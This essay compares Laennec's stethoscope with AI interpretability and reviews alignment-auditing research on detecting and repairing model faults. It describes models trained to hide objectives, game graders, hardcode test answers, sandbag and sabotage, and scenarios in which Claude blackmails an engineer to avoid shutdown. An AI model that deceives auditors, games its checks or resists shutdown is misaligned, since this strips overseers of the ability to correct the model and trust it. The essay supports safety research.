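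Laennec gave up murmurs as a sign but defended egophony, the quavering voice he linked to fluid around the lung. In 1824 Gabriel Andral, another Paris physician, reported hearing it in patients who had no fluid. Laennec argued against this in 1826 "with a vengeance", as Duffin puts it. She explains both reactions by his insistence on specificity, meaning that each sign should indicate only one lesion. False alarms were therefore a reason to give up murmurs, and he could keep egophony only by denying that its false alarms were real. Andral was right, since doctors now also hear egophony over lungs made solid by pneumonia.

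Such strictness could also lead Laennec to reject a useful sign. Inflammation of the membrane around the heart sometimes produces a creaking noise as the roughened surfaces rub together. Collin described it in two patients in 1824, and an autopsy confirmed the inflammation in one. Laennec wrote that he had once thought the noise might be a sign of the disease but no longer did. He had probably found the inflammation at many autopsies of patients in whom no one had heard creaking, since fluid can separate the surfaces and stop the noise. Although the noise was absent in many cases, it was still useful evidence of the disease when a doctor heard it.

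### Settling what the sounds meant

J. Rouanet proposed in his Paris thesis of 1832 that the heart sounds come from the valves closing. Doctors argued about this for decades, partly because they disagreed about when the ventricles contracted and so could not agree on which event each sound accompanied. Harvey had said that the beat a doctor feels on the chest comes from the ventricles contracting, but several respected physicians, including Dominic Corrigan and Joseph Beau, thought it more logical that the heart would strike the chest as it filled.

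Duffin cites the historian Pierre Huard, who credits Chauveau and Marey with ending the dispute in 1864. They passed instruments into the heart with the chest closed, and the heart's movements drew a trace on a rotating drum. Earlier doctors could not have done this with a stethoscope and an autopsy table. But James Hope and Thomas Hodgkin had already correctly interpreted some murmurs as valve disease, before anyone had established what the normal sounds were.

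AI researchers have been able to record a network's activity from the start, as the rotating drum recorded the heart's. But a recording could settle the argument about the heart because both sides already knew what an atrium and a ventricle were, and disagreed only about when each contracted. Researchers are much less certain what the parts of a network are. In its introduction to natural language autoencoders, Anthropic says it cannot directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes.

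### Planting a fault and looking for it

One way to check a reading is to train a known fault into a model and ask people who have not been told about it to find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). In a similar exercise, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly in tests.

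Auditors can sometimes find a concealed fault in these games, but people can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator and a larger set of models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 faults. One version flattered its users, one quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. The team planted each fault in two ways, using either sample conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which produced 56 models.

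The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the fault, and another language model judged whether any was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that had the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
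| A helper that had the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that chose the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Results from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only the model's outputs. Tools that read or change activations helped most on the easiest models, which had learned the fault from invented documents and had weaker training against confessing. On these models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with stronger training against confessing.

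Averages hide some large effects. In one version of the model that was selectively sceptical about AI regulation, the investigator found the fault in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. But the investigator found it in 15 runs with each of two tools that use only outputs. None of the internal tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers.

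Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. The tool was producing the sign it was supposed to detect. At other times the investigator failed to interpret a good sign. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might have made the connection, so the low scores partly reflect the investigator's ability.

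All 56 models had a fault, and the investigator was not penalized for wrong guesses, so the success rates don't show how often it would flag a healthy model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did include healthy models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the three sabotaging models had not learned to hide, and two healthy models are very few. An auditor who wrongly flagged a quarter of healthy models would still clear both 56% of the time.

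### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the company's audit of Claude Opus 4, which looked for problems such as hidden goals in a model where nobody had planted any. Success at finding planted faults matters for such an audit only if natural faults look similar inside the model.

Planted faults may be easier to read than natural ones, because developers usually plant them with a short burst of training on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models trained this way with those of the models they came from, and found clear traces of the subject. These traces were stronger than any left by ordinary chat training, which uses far more varied material. The study calls them "artificially strong" and recommends mixing as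 much unrelated data as possible into the training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it in their outputs about equally often. The internal tools were still much better at finding the quirk in some versions than in others.

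Quirks were often hardest to detect in models made by the most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of adding it afterwards. Another method trained a clean model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk only 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained ones. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy that *Narrow Finetuning* recommends, had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons, it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

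These were very small models with trivial quirks, so the percentages may not carry over to the systems people use. The result is still a reason not to trust a tool just because it did well on one set of planted faults. Szablewski and colleagues, for instance, got little valid signal from sparse autoencoders, although teams in Anthropic's 2025 game had used them to find the hidden objective. The strongest results generally came from comparing a model with a clean earlier version, which an auditor of a real system may not have. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether a deliberately faulty model's activations look natural before using it as a test.

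### Changing the prompt to find the cause

Researchers can also start from faults that nobody planted and find the causes by experiment. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a language model search other models' answers, most of them to real users' prompts, for odd behaviour. The model then edited each prompt to test which changes stopped the behaviour.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a short piece of code that generated random numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had caused the error, and the investigator could show this without examining Gemma's activations.

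The team used thousands of such experiments to test the internal tools. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, was given a conversation and a proposed edit and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three made its predictions better than they were with the conversation alone. The tools also didn't improve predictions by models from OpenAI and Google, or help after another Claude model had spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

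The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and its cause without connecting them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools succeed with planted faults. A model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active in an unrelated conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. With the misleading names, by contrast, everything relevant was already in the prompt. Testing a tool only on planted faults may therefore make it look more reliable than it is, as would testing a stethoscope only on patients with obviously abnormal heart sounds.

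They also re-examined four published successes of natural language autoencoders, including the one in which Claude answered English messages in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This makes the Russian case weaker evidence that the researchers needed to look inside the model. A guess still needs checking, though, and the Anthropic team later found the faulty training examples.

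The experiment has two limits. The predictor could read activations but not change them, since steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. And every behaviour had a cause that someone could find by editing the prompt. Companies most want internal tools for questions that no such edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones, but does not prove the tools will fail there.

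### Readings from networks that have learned nothing

Laennec's colleagues could produce a murmur by pressing on a healthy artery, so they knew that a murmur did not require a diseased valve. AI researchers can do a similar check by testing a tool on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the tool still finds convincing concepts there, its findings in a trained network need other evidence to support them.

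*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can likewise give plausible explanations of random networks.

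Researchers have known since at least 2018 that a reading can look sensible without reflecting what a model has learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes checks done in 2018 on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. In one test, the model had trained on handwritten digits with random labels, so it could only guess. Many of the maps still looked sensible and picked out the digit. Only two of the mapping methods fully passed the checks.

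Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 7 billion weights and on copies with randomised weights. They had another model name the features, then scored the names. In the larger models, the features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. In a separate control, the team kept the trained network but replaced each word's input numbers with new random ones every time the word appeared, and scores were close to chance.

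However, features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while features in the trained networks' later layers responded to a wider range of words, as an abstract concept should. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so an autoencoder can find real patterns there. Those patterns come from the text and are not evidence of what the network learned.

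Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, so they knew what the autoencoders should find. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real models, three of the four kinds of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth found 43%. All four still reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation.

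They then used real language models and kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well their features could be named, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a causal test of how precisely researchers could edit a model's knowledge through the features, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. Changing a feature and getting the expected result is therefore not enough to show that the feature is one of the network's own parts.

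The directions were not entirely random in one of the restricted versions, because training could still move each one as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn. Trained autoencoders may still find something real, but the experiment shows that a researcher cannot tell from the usual scores whether they have.

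### How many alarms are true

Doctors can now check the stethoscope against better instruments while the patient is alive. *The diagnostic accuracy of lung auscultation in adult patients* (Arts, Lim and colleagues, 2020) combined 34 studies that compared what doctors heard in the chest with X-rays, ultrasound, breathing tests or the judgment of an expert panel. Overall, listening had a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 89%. It was much better at detecting air or blood around the lung after an injury, with 70% and 99%. For pneumonia, one of Laennec's best subjects, the figures were 33% and 87%. The studies varied widely, so these are rough averages, but Arts and colleagues conclude that doctors should use a better test whenever one is available.

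How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common the condition is. If *p* is the share of cases that have it, then

share of alarms that are true = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

The table applies the overall figures to an illness that affects one patient in five and to a fault that affects one case in a thousand. No one has measured comparable figures for an internal tool on natural faults in AI models, so the right-hand column is only an illustration.

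| | One in five | One in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Real cases | 200 | 100 |
| Real cases caught | 74 | 37 |
| False alarms | 88 | 10,989 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 46% | 0.3% |

Listening is of some use for the common illness. A suspicious sound raises the chance of disease from 20% to 46%, and a normal chest lowers it to 15%. A suspicious sound is more reliable where more of the patients are ill. *Should the ultrasound probe replace your stethoscope?* compared listening with lung ultrasound in intensive care. Among patients who were not on ventilators, 56% of suspicious sounds correctly indicated abnormal lungs, although the specificity was only 79%. We can calculate from its figures that about a third of those patients had abnormal lungs. A high share of the patients on Laennec's wards were also ill, so he had the same advantage.

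For the rare fault, only about one alarm in 300 is true. A more sensitive tool would hardly help, because healthy cases far outnumber faulty ones. Even if it caught every faulty case, more than 99% of its alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be true at the original sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.96%.

After an alarm, it makes more sense to run a different kind of test, such as editing the prompt, than to repeat the same one, because the different test does not rely on the same reading of the activations. Repeating the test would help little even if its errors were independent. An examiner would then need six alarms in a row before a fault became more likely than not, and only about one real fault in 390 would set off all six. In practice the errors would not be independent, since a probe that gives a wrong result for a conversation will give the same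 wrong result when run on it again.

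## Whether faults are better sorted and repaired by internal cause

Even when an alarm is correct, developers still need to know what kind of fault they have found and how to repair it. Supporters and critics of the medical comparison disagree about whether looking inside the model helps with either. Doctors gained a lot when they stopped treating dyspnoea as one disease, because breathless patients turned out to have quite different lung conditions. Sorting faults by internal cause would help developers in a similar way if models that misbehave alike have different internal causes, or if one internal cause produces faults that look unrelated.

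### One bad lesson, many faults

The main test case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in many other ways. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. When the team changed only the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

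Sorting by behaviour would give several faults here, though they might all have one cause. Doctors faced a similar question about tuberculosis. Laennec argued that tubercles in the lungs and in other organs belonged to one disease, but Virchow later divided it again. In 1882 Robert Koch largely settled the matter in Laennec's favour by finding the bacterium responsible.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a common cause inside GPT-4o. They first produced the same effect by training the model on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. Then they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after this training, on 44 questions likely to provoke misbehaviour. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the original model with each,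 and identified the ten that controlled its misbehaviour most strongly.

They called the strongest feature the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that use role-play to get past a model's safeguards. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the badly trained models. The increase in its activity after training also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. The team's explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Training on bad answers then strengthens a character who would give them, and that character also misbehaves in other ways.

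The toxic persona does not explain all the faults, however. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it get more facts wrong, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to more factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in the first group. No single feature produced the same mixture of faults as any of the models. The faults therefore look more like several related conditions than one disease.

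Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start from a description of a trait instead of a faulty model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is the difference between two averages:

*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then *v* is (2, 0). Researchers can use *v* like a probe to monitor the trait, or steer the model away from *v* to suppress the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow training produced. But *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) warns that such vectors may be unreliable for monitoring text unlike the examples used to make them.

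### One disorder or several

Other researchers have since found similar features in models that anyone can download. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four such models on bad medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned. The team picked 126 promising features by their descriptions, and 25 of them caused misalignment when strengthened in a model without the bad training. One feature in Google's Gemma 3 raised the rate to 62%, well above the rate from the bad training. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

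The features that rose most after training were not the ones that caused the most misbehaviour when strengthened. A large change in a reading can therefore be a by-product of the fault, like the thickened heart muscle Laennec found at autopsies.

The strongest evidence against a single disorder comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several badly trained versions of the same model, Olmo 3.1. The medical and financial directions were similar (average cosine similarity 0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were almost unrelated (−0.04). They then tried removing directions from the medical version.

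| Direction removed from the medical version | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Its own | 1.3% |
| The insecure-code version's | 15.3% |

Li and colleagues rightly take this as evidence against a general misalignment direction. It also supports sorting faults by mechanism, because both versions would get the same label from their behaviour, yet the treatment derived from one made the other worse.

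A developer with the training records could have told the two versions apart without reading any activations. Li and colleagues think emergent misalignment should be studied in relation to its training data. When they kept the content of the bad examples but changed the format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, misalignment fell by about half on average. Koch's bacterium was the same kind of cause as training data, since it explained where the lesions came from.

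Behavioural tests can also divide the condition into types, given the right questions. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained versions of a Qwen model on six kinds of bad example and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code or bad security or legal advice always chose the aligned one, but they still gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% to 97% of the test questions.

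Insecure code and medical advice belong to different groups here, as they did in Olmo. But classifiers that Weckauff and colleagues trained to detect harmful behaviour from one version's activations also worked on the others, so the two groups may share part of the mechanism. The evidence so far fits a few overlapping conditions better than a single disorder or six separate ones.

### Seeing the fault before the behaviour

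Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature seemed to give an early warning, much as Laennec hoped pectoriloquy would reveal consumption before the patient felt ill.

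The fault may already have been there, in a form the test could not detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. When the code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when it was told to answer inside a piece of Python code, 22% of its answers were misaligned. The team saw some misalignment of this kind with as little as 5% insecure code. GPT-4.1, trained on a supposedly harmless version of the data in which users asked for insecure code for teaching, still gave misaligned answers 7% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class.

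If the same thing happened in OpenAI's mixtures, the feature correctly indicated a fault that the 0% score missed. This is only a guess, because the mixtures were different. It would be a success for internal readings, because the feature rose without the cue that a tester has to think of. Once someone has thought of the cue, though, an ordinary behavioural test also finds the fault.

### What repair took

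Wang and colleagues at OpenAI needed only about 120 examples of secure code to repair the model that had learned from insecure code. Retraining it on these examples cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Retraining it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well. Neither treatment used the toxic persona feature, so anyone who had noticed the misbehaviour could have tried either. After longer retraining, the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code. The health advice had apparently suppressed the wider misbehaviour without fully undoing the original training.

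Dubiński and colleagues tested this kind of repair with up to 10,000 good examples. GPT-4o then appeared aligned on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often with the coding instruction. That rate was still only 0.4%, so the repair had mostly worked.

Treatments aimed at features have had mixed results. Vetter and colleagues cut misaligned answers from 23% to under 2% in a Llama model with bad medical training by strengthening a feature for the assistant's role. But in two of the four models, weakening the features that best caused misalignment did not reliably cure it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that removing a Qwen model's own persona direction cut misalignment from about 21% to 10%, but that removing a direction from a model with a different kind of bad training did not help.

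Blocking the internal cause of a fault seems to work much better during training than afterwards. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had a Qwen model read the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one. The differences in its activations gave a small set of persona directions, which existed before any bad training. Blocking them throughout the bad training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions did almost nothing. Blocking them only after training removed about a third of the misbehaviour, and three attempts to edit the fault out of the finished weights failed.

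Prevention also kept the protected model from learning the narrow task. This may not matter when the task is giving bad advice, but it shows that the treatment was imprecise. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which pushing a model away from its persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Nadaf's own results come from one model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Still, they show that researchers can find a direction that causes a fault, and change it at will, without having a cure.

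### Training on the test

One repair at Anthropic clearly improved the test score more than it improved the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional dilemmas in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this 22% of the time.

Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on these test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues write that this approach is likely to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". The dilemmas also stop being a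 useful test, because they no longer reveal a fault that appears elsewhere. Similarly, a doctor who brings down a fever without treating the infection loses a useful sign of it.

In another set of examples, which looked much less like the test, a user faced the dilemma and asked Claude for advice. Training on these examples worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on an audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate rose to 19%.

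This is good evidence that developers should treat causes instead of symptoms, but it is not evidence for internal readings, because the team used none. The team concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, and so had not prepared Claude to act on its own with software tools. It supported this by changing the training data and measuring the results. It also changed the AI's name in one of the stories, and Claude misbehaved more when the character was not called Claude. Even the failure of the narrow repair was found by auditing behaviour. There would be some evidence for internal readings if they had distinguished the narrowly repaired model from the better one before anyone ran an audit.

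### Names for disorders

Jeong, whose Neural MRI scans a model's internals, has also proposed five disorders:

| Proposed disorder | Main feature |
|---|---|
| Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome | Instructions pull against the model's own dispositions |
| Cogitative Cascade Disorder | Gradual decline under stress, then an abrupt change in behaviour |
| Deceptive Alignment Syndrome | Good behaviour in tests, other aims in use |
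| Sycophancy-to-Subterfuge Spectrum Disorder | Flattery that can progress to deception |
| Canalization Rigidity Disorder | Behaviour too fixed to adapt to the situation |

Each of the five categories has required features, alternatives to rule out and a threshold for harm. Jeong takes this format from the 1980 edition of the American psychiatric manual, which defined most disorders by observable criteria instead of by cause. The categories likewise mostly describe what a model does, so a discipline that hopes to move AI beyond symptoms has begun with a method close to Cullen's. Emergent misalignment is not among the five, although researchers know more about its mechanism than about those of most faults.

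Jeong has applied the criteria in one case report, on the small model Mistral 7B. In a simulation, the model's survival rate ranged from 15% to 95% depending on its instructions and surroundings. Jeong first diagnosed this as a disorder, but later reclassified it as a trait that might cause trouble, because a stress test shows only what a model can do. The correction was sensible, but it leaves the scheme without a confirmed case. Jeong says the criteria should lead two examiners to the same diagnosis, but reports no test of this.

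Jeong also proposes two rules for combining scans with behaviour. If a model misbehaves but its internals look normal, the cause is probably its instructions or surroundings. If a model behaves well but its internals look abnormal, it has a latent condition. Both rules assume that a scan can distinguish abnormal internals from normal ones, and doctors have often gone wrong by making the same assumption about their tests.

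### Medicine's mixed record

Laennec could hear a tuberculous cavity in 1817, but for well over a century doctors could locate the damage in a patient's lungs and not cure the disease. Laennec died of it in 1826. Researchers had to find the bacterium before they could look for something to kill it. Albert Schatz isolated streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis, in 1943, though the bacteria often became resistant until doctors learned to combine drugs.

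AI researchers do not face a delay of that kind, since they can alter a network minutes after finding a feature. But quick access does not guarantee a good treatment. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers have made a model worse by removing the wrong direction, and have lost the skill they were training even when they removed the right one. The gap between diagnosis and cure is likely to be much shorter for AI than for medicine, but some faults may still go uncured for as long as the model is in use.

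Irritable bowel syndrome causes real pain, but routine tests and scans usually look normal, so doctors still diagnose it mainly from what patients report. Faults in AI models can also be hard to find by looking inside. Gemma gave wrong answers about a piece of code because of its misleading names, and internal tools did not help researchers predict this. The agent that rewrote its own rules had the same weights throughout. A developer who insisted on an internal finding might dismiss a user's justified complaint, much as some doctors dismiss patients whose results are normal.

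In other people, a test finds something that would never have harmed them. After doctors in South Korea began offering thyroid ultrasound scans to healthy people, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose to about 15 times its 1993 level by 2011, while deaths hardly changed. Many patients had an operation they probably did not need. The toxic persona feature could also lead to unnecessary treatment, because it responds to villains' speech, which a novelist may want a model to write. Such treatment can do harm in models too. When Nadaf blocked changes to a model's weights along directions linked to the persona, the model became much worse at portraying a bad character on request. Blocking changes along random directions did not have this effect.

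Developers can investigate overdiagnosis better than doctors. No one can observe what would have happened to the same patient without treatment, so doctors have to compare large groups. A developer can treat one copy of a model, leave another alone, and give both the same work. This comparison might miss a fault that appears only in response to a rare cue, but it can show whether a common finding usually matters.

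### A fair trial of the two methods

Researchers could also use copies of models to compare sorting faults by symptom with sorting them by internal cause. They would collect several dozen models, some healthy and the rest with faults that arose in different ways. The faults should preferably come from ordinary development, because tools can do better on planted ones. One team would study only the models' behaviour, a second would also read their activations, and a third would have the training records instead of the activations. With the same time and computing power, each team would predict which of several repairs would work best for each model, or whether it needed none.

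The organisers would then apply every repair to a copy of every model. They would judge the results with audits that no team had seen, including prompts that resemble the original training data, and check which useful abilities each repair had damaged. If the team with activations chose better repairs than the other two, that would be strong evidence for sorting faults by internal mechanism. If the behavioural team did just as well, developers could skip looking inside the models. If the team with the training records chose the best repairs, causes would matter, but developers would do better to look for them in the data.

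Nobody has run such a trial. The Olmo experiment provides a small part of the evidence, because the medical and insecure-code directions were nearly unrelated and swapping them backfired. But it tested only one swap between two versions of one model, and the researchers had created both faults themselves. The trial would also not explain why one bad lesson spreads so widely. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers an alternative to the toxic persona explanation, in which bad training damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes training a model on harmful examples while preserving how it answers in other characters' voices. If the assistant still turned harmful, a shift towards a bad character would be enough to explain the fault. If it did not, developers might need to repair such a model by restoring the boundaries between characters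 rather than suppressing one of them.
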